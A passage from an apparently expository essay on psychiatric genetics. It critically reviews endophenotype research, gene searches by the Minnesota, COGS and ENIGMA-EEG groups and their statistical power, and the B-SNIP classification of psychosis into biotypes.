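Searching the whole genome therefore takes only five times as many people as testing a single variant, and the size of the effect affects the number needed far more.

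The antisaccade variant has a frequency of 31 per cent, and each copy changed the error score by 0.14 standard deviations, so the variant explains about 0.8 per cent of the variance (2 × 0.31 × 0.69 × 0.14²). Iacono calls the estimate "undoubtedly inflated". The winner's curse explains the inflation, because in a sample of 4,469 people only variants estimated to explain at least 0.66 per cent of the variance reach significance.

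According to Iacono, the largest effect for the P300 would need a sample of over 20,000 to reach significance. This implies that it explains no more than 0.2 per cent of the variance. Iacono's figure presumably allows for some inflation, because a scan of this size will by chance alone turn up a variant that seems to explain about half a per cent. If no variant explains more than 0.2 per cent, it would take at least 130 variants, and probably many more, to account for 26 per cent of the variance.

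With 4,469 unrelated people, the search would have had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explained 1 per cent of the variance, and less than a 1 per cent chance if the variant explained 0.2 per cent. The real chances were a little lower because the sample included relatives, who add less information than unrelated people. The team could therefore easily have missed small effects, but would almost certainly have found any common variant that explained 4.1 per cent of the variance in one of these measures, as COMT first seemed to for card sorting.

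### The debate over gene discovery

Vrieze and colleagues had hoped to find variants for measures of brain function with fewer than 5,000 people, because earlier studies had done so for cholesterol, bone density and the QT interval. Studies of height and body mass index, however, had needed closer to 20,000.

Iacono, Vaidyanathan, Vrieze and Malone concluded in their summary of the project, *Knowns and unknowns for psychophysiological endophenotypes* (2014), that endophenotypes are "not simpler genetically than clinical phenotypes" and so are unlikely to help find genes for psychiatric disorders. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the P300 could involve half as many variants as schizophrenia and still have yielded no findings in 4,211 people. Vrieze and colleagues made the narrower claim that any advantage was too small to detect in a sample of this size, and they thought some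 other endophenotypes might still work. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a modest genetic advantage can't make up for the cost of bringing tens of thousands of people into a laboratory.

In *The genetic architecture of psychophysiological phenotypes*, a commentary in the same issue, Munafò and Flint (2014) found the results consistent with their 2007 argument. They proposed reversing the order of the work, so that geneticists first find variants through very large studies of diagnoses and questionnaires, which are cheap to collect, and then use laboratory measures to learn what those variants do. They cited cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, as a measure that had already been useful in this way.

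The second step needs far fewer people. Suppose a variant with a frequency of 30 per cent explains 0.2 per cent of the variance in the P300. Finding it by searching the genome takes about 20,000 people, but testing its effect on the P300 takes about 4,000 if a study of schizophrenia has already identified it. Munafò and Flint also suggest inviting only people with two copies of the same version. About 1,650 people, half with each version, would then be enough.

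*Arguments for the sake of endophenotypes*, a defence of the concept by Glahn, Knowles and colleagues, including Irving Gottesman, appeared earlier in 2014, before the Minnesota results. They repeat the case that endophenotypes may be genetically simpler, with larger effects. They also argue that an endophenotype can rank people whom a diagnosis treats as the same, and that this extra information about each person should increase statistical power even if the traits aren't genetically simpler.

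Case-control studies are already efficient for rare disorders. Under the liability model, if a disorder affects 1 per cent of people, a study with equal numbers of patients and controls yields about 1.8 times as much information per person as a perfect measure of liability in people chosen at random, because patients come from the extreme end of the scale. Ranking the patients by liability would add information, but only if thousands of them came to the laboratory, and recruiting enough people was already the obstacle.

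Glahn and colleagues also wanted to move towards traits closer to the genes, such as levels of gene products and proteins. This is more promising, given the large effects that single variants have on gene expression. Since there are tens of thousands of such traits, they recommend screening them automatically with a score called the Endophenotype Ranking Value:

ERV = | √(heritability of illness) × √(heritability of trait) × genetic correlation |

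The genetic correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much the genetic effects on the illness and the trait coincide. A trait with a high score is heritable and shares much of its genetics with the illness. But the formula, like the five criteria, does not include the number of variants.

The Minnesota group stood by its conclusion in later reviews. In *Endophenotype best practices*, Iacono, Malone and Vrieze (2017) wrote that endophenotype research was "being oversold" as a way to find genes with the small samples typical of EEG laboratories. In 2018 Iacono wrote that no psychiatric endophenotype had widely accepted, verified variants except resting heart rate, which hardly anyone had studied as an endophenotype. His verdict carries some weight because he had spent decades on these measures and still thought them valuable. He pointed to studies in which they predicted later psychiatric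 problems, in one case over 12 years, and suggested following young people whose results indicated high risk.

The group also began to use the word "endophenotype" more strictly. *Endophenotype best practices* distinguishes "candidate" endophenotypes from full ones, which must be associated with identified variants, as *Using multivariate endophenotypes to identify psychophysiological mechanisms associated with polygenic scores* explains. By that standard, the P300 was still a candidate after decades of research. The later paper tests the Minnesota measures against polygenic scores for substance use, schizophrenia and education, roughly as Munafò and Flint had recommended.

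Antisaccade errors have fairly good support from this kind of test. They rose slightly with genetic risk for schizophrenia in the Bonn study described earlier, and Coors and colleagues found no such link for a control task in which people looked at the target. The shared genetics therefore seems to involve suppressing a response more than moving the eyes.

### Larger EEG samples

The international group ENIGMA-EEG tried to overcome the shortage of participants by pooling data. In 2018 *Genome-wide association analysis links multiple psychiatric liability genes to oscillatory brain activity*, by Smit, Wright and colleagues, combined resting EEG recordings from 8,425 people in five cohorts, including 4,026 from the Minnesota sample. A study of this size has 80 per cent power to detect a variant that explains about 0.5 per cent of the variance, but detecting one that explains 0.2 per cent requires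 a far larger sample.

Two variants passed the usual significance threshold, both for the strength of the alpha rhythm, with p-values of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. Neither result was significant after correction for the six EEG measures the group had tested.

Gene-level tests found that 24 genes in one region of chromosome 3 were associated with the alpha rhythm. The region also contains variants linked to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so these are not 24 separate findings. The group also confirmed an association between the beta rhythm and GABRA2, a gene linked to alcohol dependence. This is a rare success for an older candidate gene, but the confirmation is not fully independent, because the original evidence came from the Collaborative Study on the Genetics of Alcoholism (COGA), an American family study that also contributed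 2,152 of the 8,425 participants.

The P300 has had less attention. *The collaborative study on the genetics of alcoholism*, a review of COGA's research on brain function, describes a genome-wide search that found significant variants in KCNJ6, a potassium channel gene. The trait was the strength of the theta rhythm during the P300 task, rather than the height of the P300 itself. The follow-up study also used COGA participants.

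Smit, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) described the plans of ENIGMA-EEG, which had left the P300 for future work, in *Large‐scale collaboration in ENIGMA‐EEG*. They wrote that large case-control studies had "surpassed" the idea of using EEG to find genes for psychiatric disorders. The group still needed bigger samples, but its main aim was now to explain how the variants those studies found affect the brain.

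## The Consortium on the Genetics of Schizophrenia

The Consortium on the Genetics of Schizophrenia (COGS), a group of American universities, followed the strategy Gottesman and Gould had described much more closely than the Minnesota project did. From 2003 it tested patients and their healthy relatives on 12 candidate endophenotypes. It then looked for the genes behind them with a candidate-gene study, a linkage scan and finally a GWAS. Its researchers included Robert Freedman, whose Denver group had reported the P50 linkage, and David Braff of San Diego, who had worked on startle in schizophrenia since the 1970s.

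### Families and measures

In the first phase, COGS-1, seven sites recruited 296 families between 2003 and 2008. Each family had a member with schizophrenia, at least one healthy sibling and, where possible, both parents. The sites tested 1,004 people and obtained usable DNA from 1,286. The second phase, COGS-2, ran from 2010 to 2014 at five sites and compared patients with unrelated controls. Braff (2018), in *21.2 FAMILIAL RISK FOR SCHIZOPHRENIA*, reports 1,411 patients and 1,500 controls for this phase.

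COGS-1 required a healthy sibling because an ill and a healthy child of the same parents should differ widely on the tests, which helps a genetic analysis of test scores. As a result, only 16 of the 710 sibling pairs included two people with schizophrenia, too few to check whether a genomic region linked to a test score also affects the risk of illness. COGS-1 also could not estimate the genetic correlation between its measures and schizophrenia.

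*Genome-Wide Linkage Analyses of 12 Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia* (2013) gives the heritability of each measure in these families:

| Measure | What it involves | Heritability | People with usable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepulse inhibition | How much a faint sound softens the startle at a loud one 60 milliseconds later | 29% | 701 |
| P50 suppression | The brain's response to two clicks | 20% | 568 |
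| Antisaccade task | Looking away from a sudden target | 36% | 825 |
| Continuous Performance Test | Watching for targets among degraded images | 34% | 881 |
| California Verbal Learning Test | Recalling 16 spoken items, five times over | 26% | 949 |
| Letter-Number Span | Putting a jumble of letters and numbers in order from memory | 34% | 951 |
| Abstraction and mental flexibility | Picking the odd one out of four objects | 25% | 888 |
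| Face memory | Recognising 20 faces among others | 30% | 912 |
| Spatial memory | The same task with geometric shapes | 34% | 900 |
| Spatial processing | Matching the angle between two lines | 52% | 837 |
| Sensorimotor dexterity | Clicking quickly on a shrinking target | 38% | 898 |
| Emotion recognition | Naming the emotion in a face | 16% | 896 |

These figures are fairly low. The Minnesota team, for example, put the heritability of antisaccade errors at about half. Choosing families with one ill and one healthy child probably lowers the estimates, because it selects siblings who differ. But a study without twins can't easily separate the effects of genes from those of a shared household, which pushes the estimates up.

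P50 suppression had low heritability even though COGS scored it as the difference between the two waves, which was more heritable in these families than the usual ratio. According to Harvey, the first COGS estimate was only 10 per cent. If a single dominant gene caused most poor suppression, as the 1997 linkage model assumed, heritability should be much higher than 10 or 20 per cent, unless noise in the recordings hid most of it.

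*Comparison of the Heritability of Schizophrenia and Endophenotypes* (Light, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) found that schizophrenia was about as heritable as the tests in the COGS families, at 31 per cent against an average of 30 per cent for the 12 measures. Twin studies usually put the heritability of schizophrenia at about 80 per cent, and the COGS estimate came close to that when the researchers kept only the families with more than one affected member. The 31 per cent therefore reflects how COGS chose its families more than how heritable schizophrenia is.

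On average, patients did worst on these measures and their healthy relatives fell between patients and controls, as the liability model predicts. But *Association Analysis of 94 Candidate Genes and Schizophrenia-Related Endophenotypes*, which used six of the main measures and eight scores derived from the same tests, found that patients and controls differed reliably on only ten of the 14. *Characterization of Neurophysiologic and Neurocognitive Biomarkers* reports that most such measures were stable over a year in both patients and controls and changed little with symptoms.

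### The candidate-gene array

Tiffany Greenwood and colleagues began the gene search with a custom chip that covered 94 genes chosen for their biology or because of earlier reports, including COMT, CHRNA7 and NRG1. *Analysis of 94 Candidate Genes and 12 Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia* (2011) describes the results in 130 of the families. The team tested each of 1,385 usable variants against each of 12 measures, for a total of 16,620 tests with about 370 people in each.

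The strongest association was between a variant in NRG1 and spatial processing, with a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. It just missed the threshold of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole set of tests, though that threshold is strict because some of the measures overlap. For at least one measure, 147 variants had a p-value below 0.01. About 157 would be expected if none of the variants had any effect and the measures were independent. There was a slight excess at stricter levels, with 27 variants below 0.001 compared with about 17 expected by chance.

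Greenwood's team used a new test to make a much stronger claim. They resampled the families 10,000 times to see how far each result could vary by chance, and found 47 results more extreme than anything in the resamples. They estimated that 93 per cent of the 47 were real. But a result outside 10,000 resamples corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.0002, and the main analysis of the same data had only 27 variants even below 0.001. The two methods give conflicting results, and resampling may be the less reliable here, since some variants on the chip were uncommon and few of the 130 families would have carried them.

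The team also highlighted genes associated with several measures, particularly ERBB4 (eight measures) and NRG1 (five), which work together in brain development. Both genes are large, and the chip included 135 variants in ERBB4 and 115 in NRG1. With that many variants tested at p < 0.01, and allowing for neighbouring variants that carry the same information, chance would connect each gene with about seven of the 12 measures. The result for GRM1, a glutamate receptor gene, is more interesting because it was associated with at least five measures, whereas about two would be expected by chance from its 24 variants on the chip.

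### The linkage scan

The 2013 scan used all 296 families and about 6,000 markers across the genome. One region, on chromosome 3, passed the significance threshold of a lod score of 3.6, scoring 4.0 for the antisaccade task. A region on chromosome 1 fell just short, scoring 3.5 for emotion recognition. A second method of analysis gave these regions lower scores, 2.4 and 2.5 respectively. Including these two, 12 regions scored at least 2.2, the "suggestive" level, by one method or the other.

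That is about what chance would produce. Eric Lander and Leonid Kruglyak proposed these thresholds in 1995, setting them so that, by chance alone, a scan would reach the suggestive level about once and one scan in 20 would reach the significant level. Twelve scans should therefore give about 12 suggestive regions and 0.6 significant ones even if there is nothing to find.

The scan also had very little power. It had an 80 per cent chance of finding a gene at the suggestive level only if that gene explained 35 to 40 per cent of the variance in a measure. For nine of the 12 measures, all genetic influences together explained less than 35 per cent. The scan could therefore have missed a gene even if it accounted for all the genetic influence on one of those measures, and it was even less likely to detect any one of hundreds of genes with small effects. The near-significant result for emotion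 recognition is especially doubtful, because that measure had a heritability of just 16 per cent.

COGS also tested the 1997 P50 linkage directly, but no region reached even the suggestive level for that measure. Given the scan's power, this failure to replicate the chromosome 15 finding is only weak evidence against it.

Comparison with other family studies didn't help much. Almasy, Gur and colleagues (2008) had scanned 43 large families and found linkage on chromosome 5 for abstraction and mental flexibility (*A Genome Screen for Quantitative Trait Loci Influencing Schizophrenia and Neurocognitive Phenotypes*). COGS found a lod score above 1 for the same measure in the same place, but scores of that size turn up by chance several times in every scan.

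### The genome-wide association study

Greenwood, Lazzeroni and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide Association of Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia*, tested 6.2 million variants in 623 patients and 910 controls, nearly all from outside the COGS-1 families' own members. They dropped the P50 and kept the other 11 measures. Seven regions passed the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸:

- spatial processing (two regions, on chromosomes 14 and 19)
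- the antisaccade task (chromosome 9)
- the Continuous Performance Test (chromosome 5)
- abstraction and mental flexibility (chromosome 10, near the gene NRG3)
- face memory (chromosome 3)
- sensorimotor dexterity (chromosome 9, in a different place from the antisaccade result)

This looks like a far better result than the Minnesota project got from nearly three times as many people. Eleven scans should produce only about half a false positive in total, so chance alone is not enough to explain seven hits. But for the hits to be real, their effects would have to be surprisingly large. By the power rule given earlier, a study of 1,533 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 2.6 per cent of the variance; Greenwood and colleagues put the figure at 2.5 per cent. To reach significance, a variant has to appear to explain about 1.9 per cent. If its true effect is 0.2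 per cent, the maximum for the P300 by Iacono's figures, a study of this size has roughly one chance in 9,000 of detecting it.

Rare variants may account for some of the hits. Each copy of the dexterity variant lowered the score by an estimated 1.1 standard deviations, yet the variant explained only 2 per cent of the variance. This implies a frequency of about 1 per cent, or some 30 copies in the whole sample. The analysis split the sample into five groups by ancestry, diagnosis and phase of the study, so each group had only a handful of carriers, and a few people with very poor scores could have produced the result. Greenwood's team say this association needs further validation. The Continuous Performance Test variant has a smaller effect and is presumably common, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

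The team made no correction for testing 11 measures, on the grounds that each was a subject of research in its own right and could have had its own paper. That is a reasonable convention for someone interested in one measure. For someone asking whether the project as a whole found genes, the threshold should be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the best result, near NRG3, had a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. (The published effect for that variant, −0.56, also lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.20 to −0.07, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.)

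Genetic results for the antisaccade task differ between laboratories. The COGS linkage and GWAS signals were on different chromosomes, and neither matched the Minnesota or B-SNIP finding. Small studies of a polygenic trait can each find a different real variant, but four false or inflated results would also disagree.

### The weaker signals

Greenwood's team put more weight on the overall pattern. They relaxed the threshold to p < 10⁻⁴ and counted 1,070 associated regions, which overlapped with 39 of the 108 regions then known to affect schizophrenia. But 11 GWAS with about a million tests each should produce around 1,100 results below 10⁻⁴ by chance. Scattered across the genome, 1,070 regions would average about one per 3 million DNA letters. The team counted a match when a variant fell within 100,000 letters of a relevant gene, and some of these genes are very long, so many of the 39 matches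 would have occurred by chance.

They also reported that most genes in a network identified from the COGS-1 families had some support in the new sample, at p < 0.01. This test is very easy to pass, because a gene with no effect has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one such result if 50 independent variants in it are tested against 11 measures.

Polygenic scores suggest that the genetic effects shared by schizophrenia and its endophenotypes are likely to be small. *A polygenic risk score analysis of psychosis endophenotypes* examined 4,242 patients, relatives and controls at 11 sites in Europe and Australia. The schizophrenia score explained 0.2 per cent of the variance in block design, a test of copying patterns. Each COGS hit appears to explain about ten times as much on its own.

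### The investigators' own view

An early outside review of the COGS measures, *Neurophyisological and Neurocognitive Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia Genetics Research* (Joo, 2008), found little convincing evidence that the measures were genetically much simpler than schizophrenia. In the 2013 linkage paper, COGS investigators conceded that the measures "appear to be highly polygenic", but suggested that more refined measures might still give a purer signal.

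Later statements were more confident. Braff described the COGS samples as modest for case-control work but "quite powerful for gene finding" with quantitative measures. The 2019 paper likewise claims up to ten times the power of a case-control study of similar size. A tenfold advantage is about right in comparison with diagnosing people sampled at random, because only one in 100 will have schizophrenia. In such a sample, a perfect measure of liability would give about 14 times as much information per person as the diagnosis. But case-control studies recruit equal numbers of patients and controls, which more than cancels this advantage, as calculated earlier.

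More data from the same project would not have changed the findings much. Analysing all 2,911 people in COGS-2 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 1.4 per cent of the variance, but detecting one that explains 0.2 per cent would take nearly seven times as many people.

### Testing at many sites, and a model of daily functioning

COGS showed that different laboratories could run these tests in the same way. In the heritability analysis, the testing site had no significant effect on scores for 10 of the 12 measures. The physiological tests were harder to complete. Of the 1,004 people tested, 95 per cent had usable data for Letter-Number Span but only 57 per cent did for the P50, a serious loss because each recording takes a laboratory visit.

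The large patient sample in COGS-2 was also useful for studying why some patients manage daily life much better than others, a question that doesn't involve genes. In 2017 Michael Thomas and colleagues analysed data from 1,415 COGS-2 patients. They measured early auditory processing with brain waves that follow an unexpected sound, including mismatch negativity, which appears even when a person isn't paying attention. They fitted a model in which early auditory processing affects cognition, and cognition affects functioning both directly and through negative symptoms such as loss of motivation.

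The strength of each link is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the variable before it. The link from auditory processing to cognition was 0.37, and the direct link from cognition to functioning was 0.26. Better cognition also went with fewer negative symptoms (−0.16), which in turn went with better functioning (−0.75). Multiplying along each route and adding the two gives the total:

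0.37 × [0.26 + (−0.16 × −0.75)] = 0.14

A patient whose auditory processing is one standard deviation better would be expected to function 0.14 standard deviations better, so auditory processing accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in functioning between patients. The model fits the idea that problems begin with early perception and build up from there. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time and assumed the direction of each effect. A general factor, such as the severity of the illness, could worsen all four variables without any of them affecting the others.

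A better test is to change one variable and measure the effect on the others. Greenwood and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which targeted cognitive training improved patients' verbal memory and, they say, their daily functioning. This result supports the model's later link, from cognition to functioning, more than its claim that the problems start in the early stages of hearing.

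## B-SNIP and the division of psychosis into biotypes

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), another American consortium, began in 2007. Its participants also supplied the data for the GWAS of eye movements described earlier. While COGS was searching for the genes behind its measures, B-SNIP used many of the same tests, at first to look for laboratory measures that would tell apart schizophrenia, psychotic bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of mania or depression. None of the measures did this well enough to be useful. On most of them, patients with schizophrenia did worst and patients with bipolar disorder did best, but the groups overlapped a great deal.

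B-SNIP's researchers decided that the diagnoses might be the problem. If each diagnosis covers several diseases, grouping patients by the measures might work better than grouping them by diagnosis. B-SNIP therefore used the traits to define the groups, which reversed the endophenotype strategy. Gottesman and Gould had taken the diagnosis as given and required a trait to be associated with it.

A trait's lack of specificity also matters less for this purpose. Iacono notes that half of 36 electrophysiological endophenotypes were associated with three to seven disorders. This is a problem for anyone who wants a marker specific to schizophrenia, but it would be expected if the same biological problem can lead to several diagnoses. He named B-SNIP's groups as one of the remaining uses for endophenotypes and thought they might even help find genes.

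### The sample and the tests

Clementz, Sweeney and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Distinct Psychosis Biotypes Using Brain-Based Biomarkers*, used data from 711 patients: 312 with schizophrenia, 173 with schizoaffective disorder and 226 with psychotic bipolar disorder. They also tested 883 of the patients' parents, siblings and children, and 278 healthy people. Most patients were on medication and had been ill for years. Everyone did the same tests:

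- The Brief Assessment of Cognition in Schizophrenia (BACS), which covers memory, speed and reasoning.
- A stop-signal task, in which a person responds quickly to a cue but must hold back if a stop sign appears.
- Eye-movement tasks: the antisaccade task and a simpler version in which a person looks towards the target.
- EEG recordings during paired clicks, as in the P50 test, and during a series of tones in which the person listens for a rare one.

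### How the group built the biotypes

The group first picked the 39 measures on which patients and healthy people differed, 31 of which came from the EEG. Many of these overlapped, so the group used principal component analysis, which replaces a set of correlated measures with a smaller number of weighted sums. This left nine composites: one for cognition, one for the stop-signal task, two for eye movements and five for the EEG.

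The group then sorted the patients with k-means clustering, without using their diagnoses. The method treats each person's nine scores as a point in nine-dimensional space. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats until nobody changes group.

The researcher has to choose how many clusters k-means will make. Clementz's group did this by comparing the real data with shuffled data, in which one person's cognitive score might be paired with another's eye-movement score. Four clusters gave the largest improvement over the shuffled data, but not significantly more than three, so they chose three and called them "biotypes". A second method also favoured three.

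A formula based on the nine composites could then place 91 per cent of patients in the correct biotype, but only 45 per cent in the correct diagnosis. The comparison is unfair because the group had derived the biotypes from those same composites, while psychiatrists make diagnoses from interviews.

### The three biotypes

The table gives the 2016 averages as differences from healthy people, in standard deviations. The clustering used the first four rows only.

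| Measure | Bipolar | Schizo-affective | Schizo-phrenia | Biotype 1 | Biotype 2 | Biotype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | −1.01 | −1.51 | −1.83 | −2.58 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| Antisaccade errors | 1.36 | 1.66 | 2.45 | 3.32 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Brain response 100 ms after a sound (N100) | −0.47 | −0.62 | −0.67 | −1.36 | −0.11 | −0.44 |
| Background EEG activity | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.55 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
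| Loss of grey matter, patients | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Loss of grey matter, relatives | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Cognition, relatives | −0.25 | −0.42 | −0.46 | −0.86 | −0.45 | −0.03 |

People in Biotype 1 have poor cognition, and their brains respond weakly to sounds. People in Biotype 2 also have poor cognition, but their brains respond to sounds at near-normal strength and have too much background activity. In Biotype 3, cognition and most of the EEG are close to normal, even though these patients have had hallucinations or delusions like the others.

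Every biotype included patients with all three diagnoses. Schizophrenia made up 59 per cent of Biotype 1 and 32 per cent of Biotype 3, while bipolar disorder made up 20 and 44 per cent respectively. Patients in Biotypes 1 and 2 had almost equally severe symptoms, so a clinician could hardly tell them apart by interview.

The measure of background neural activity shows why biotypes are appealing. Patients with each diagnosis had almost exactly the same average as healthy people, so a conventional study would have dropped the measure. In *Psychosis Biotypes Versus Clinical Syndromes Through the Prism of Intrinsic Neural Activity*, Clementz, Pearlson and colleagues (2018) attributed its neglect to diagnoses that mix patients who have too little activity with patients who have too much. But any measure on which patients are normal on average will have high and low scorers, and the clustering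 used this measure to separate them. A wider spread of scores in patients than in healthy people would be better evidence for two opposite abnormalities.

### Relatives and brain scans

The group kept the relatives and the brain scans out of the clustering so that it could use them as a check. Patients in Biotype 1 had lost the most grey matter and those in Biotype 3 the least, and their relatives followed the same order.

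Yet grey matter differs nearly as much between diagnoses. The gap between the most and least affected groups was 0.40 standard deviations for biotypes and 0.35 for diagnoses. Among the relatives it was 0.30 and 0.25. In all five brain regions that the group compared, patients' losses were largest in Biotype 1, smaller in Biotype 2 and smallest in Biotype 3. That looks more like one scale of severity than three different diseases. A later study of how grey matter in different parts of the brain varies together, *Brain gray matter network organization in psychotic disorders*, also found the most severe changes in Biotype 1 and minimal ones in Biotype 3.

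Machine learning has produced similar results. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* describes classifiers that tried to distinguish each group of patients from healthy people using brain scans alone. Accuracy was 70, 65 and 56 per cent for the three biotypes, an average of 64 per cent, and 64, 64 and 59 per cent for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, an average of 62 per cent. Only the Biotype 1 classifier didn't also flag patients from other biotypes. But people whose scans looked more like Biotype 1, including healthy people, tended to have had lower general ability before any illness, so the classifier may have been detecting something that isn't particular to psychosis.

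Biotypes had their clearest advantage over diagnoses in the relatives' cognition. Relatives of Biotype 1 and Biotype 3 patients differed by 0.83 standard deviations, about four times the gap between relatives of patients with schizophrenia and relatives of patients with bipolar disorder. However, cognitive ability runs in families, and the clustering had grouped patients partly by cognition. The patients themselves differed by 2.23 standard deviations, so the gap between their relatives was 37 per cent as large. An ordinary continuous trait would produce the same pattern, just as the relatives of very short people tend to be shorter than average.

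Relatives in the 2016 study fitted the scheme only partly on background activity, which is less closely tied to general ability. Relatives of Biotype 2 patients had raised activity (0.32), as the patients did, but relatives of Biotype 1 patients did not have low activity (0.08). In *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024) rescored the recordings and left out relatives with psychosis. They reported that the remaining relatives resembled the patients they were related to on background activity, as well as on cognition, antisaccades and the strength of brain responses. Because these relatives did not have psychosis, medication is unlikely to explain the resemblance.

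### A second sample

Clementz, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosis Biotypes*, repeated the whole procedure in 717 new patients. They again chose three clusters, and the average profiles closely matched those in the first sample. To check individual assignments, they classified the patients in one sample using the cluster centres from the other. About 89 per cent of patients were assigned to the same biotype as in their own sample's clustering, compared with about a third expected by chance.

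The biotypes had changed somewhat since 2016, though. The group had updated its EEG scoring and applied the new method to both samples. Biotype 2 now made the most antisaccade errors, where Biotype 1 had in 2016. Biotype 1's response to the second of two clicks had gone from relatively strong to weak. The rescoring increased Biotype 1 from 198 to 263 of the original 711 patients, according to *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum*, an August 2026 commentary from Psychiatry at the Margins. At least 65 people, or 9 per cent of the sample, therefore changed biotype without being retested.

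Parker and colleagues later asked how large a sample k-means needs to place people consistently. They drew many samples of different sizes from 1,907 patients, clustered each one and compared the results with the clustering of all 1,907. They concluded that at least 1,100 patients were necessary. The first two B-SNIP samples each had about 700. (Three-quarters of the 1,907 came from those two samples, so this larger analysis is not another replication.)

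All of this work comes from one consortium, which used the same tests and analysis throughout. Replication by independent laboratories would be a harder test, especially if they scored the EEG in their own way, since rescoring made such a difference within B-SNIP.

It is also unclear whether people stay in the same biotype over time. Clementz and colleagues tested 94 people, 72 of them patients, three times over a year and found that the nine composites were stable, with reliabilities from 0.76 to 0.95. But reliable composites don't guarantee that people keep the same biotype. If a researcher divides a single normally distributed score into thirds, about one person in four will change thirds on retesting, even when the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9.

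### Groups or a continuum?

The main objection to the biotypes is that k-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst specifies. If an analyst specifies three clusters for the heights of a thousand adults, k-means will divide them into short, medium and tall people. Those groups will have very different averages, and another thousand adults will produce nearly the same groups, but neither result would show that there are three distinct kinds of height.

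This makes some of B-SNIP's most striking numbers hard to interpret. When Clementz and colleagues combined the two samples, the centres of the biotypes were 2.07 to 2.64 standard deviations apart, whereas those of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were only 0.89 apart. But the biotypes are no further apart than k-means would make them if the patients formed a single round cloud, with every measure following a bell curve and no gaps. It would cut that cloud into three wedges with centres about 2.6 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each wedge.

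The 89 per cent agreement has the same weakness. People who do badly on one test tend to do badly on others, so real data form an elongated cloud rather than a round one. K-means will cut two samples with the same elongated shape in roughly the same places. The replication is good evidence that the shape is real, but it can't show that there are gaps between the groups.

Parker and colleagues acknowledge that clustering gives "solutions regardless of whether subgroups are present". They applied 24 methods for choosing the number of clusters, and most selected three. Many such methods only compare solutions with two or more clusters, so they can't return one as the answer. The shuffling test from 2016 can, but shuffling removes every correlation between the measures. Real data can therefore appear more clustered than shuffled data simply because the measures are correlated, even if there are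 no separate groups.

A single scale of severity doesn't fit all the data either. The commentary in Psychiatry at the Margins cites a B-SNIP analysis in which one dimension, anchored in cognition, accounted for 95.5 per cent of the brain-structure variables but only 65 per cent of the cognitive and physiological ones. Most of the evidence for differences beyond severity comes from EEG. In the replication paper, background activity in the silences between pairs of clicks was low in Biotype 1 and high in Biotype 2, but did not differ between diagnoses. Some agreement with the biotypes was inevitable, because this activity came from the same recordings as some of the measures used to define them.

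More independent evidence comes from a separate test in which 437 people heard a sound that pulsed 40 times a second. The brain's response was again weakest in Biotype 1 and strongest in Biotype 2. Group membership explained about 5 per cent of the variation in this response, calculated from the published statistics. The result supports a second dimension, running from weak to excessive brain activity, but patients could lie anywhere along it. If so, a person's scores on the two dimensions would be more informative than the label "Biotype 2".

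### Genetic differences between biotypes

When the first results appeared, Carol Tamminga, one of B-SNIP's leaders, told Psychiatric News (2015) she expected that "each of these biotypes will have a distinctive genetic profile". The 2016 paper suggested that Biotypes 1 and 2 would be more useful for studying inherited risk, and Biotype 3 for studying new mutations and environmental causes.

The family histories only slightly supported this. Psychotic disorders affected 14 per cent of relatives in Biotype 1, 12 per cent in Biotype 2 and 9 per cent in Biotype 3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The difference became significant (p = 0.02) when the group also counted related personality disorders.

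A genome-wide search within a biotype would again have too few participants. The full B-SNIP sample has about 630 patients in each biotype and 895 healthy people. A comparison of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a common variant only if the variant raised the odds of illness by about two-thirds or more. Most common variants found in large schizophrenia studies raise the odds by around a tenth or less. If biotypes were genetically simpler diseases, some variants might have effects large enough to detect, but researchers had already hoped for this with the individual traits and had not found it.

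Polygenic scores are a more realistic tool. With 630 people in each of two biotypes, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average score of 0.16 standard deviations. A positive result would be hard to interpret, however, because biotypes 1 and 3 differ greatly in cognition, which is heritable, so they should differ in the variants that affect cognition whether or not they are separate diseases. Stronger evidence that they are separate diseases would be a finding that relatives who both have psychosis share a biotype much more often than their cognitive scores alone would predict.

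### The clozapine trial

A classification can be useful without matching natural divisions. Doctors treat blood pressure above a cut-off, even though it varies continuously, because treatment helps people above the cut-off. The most important question about biotypes is therefore whether they predict which treatment will work.

Giving every patient an EEG and eye-movement tests would be impractical, so B-SNIP developed a shortcut called ADEPT. The commentary reports that ADEPT identifies a person's biotype from 10 or 11 clinical interview ratings with an accuracy of about 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a few cognitive tests raises this to about 0.95. The interview mainly separates Biotype 3 from the other two.

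The leading treatment hypothesis is that clozapine, the most effective antipsychotic, may especially suit patients in Biotype 1. Doctors use it sparingly because it has serious side effects and requires regular blood tests. Clozapine strengthens slow brain rhythms that are weak in Biotype 1. In B-SNIP's data, Biotype 1 patients who took it had roughly normal background brain activity, while those in Biotypes 2 and 3 who took it were further from normal than other patients.

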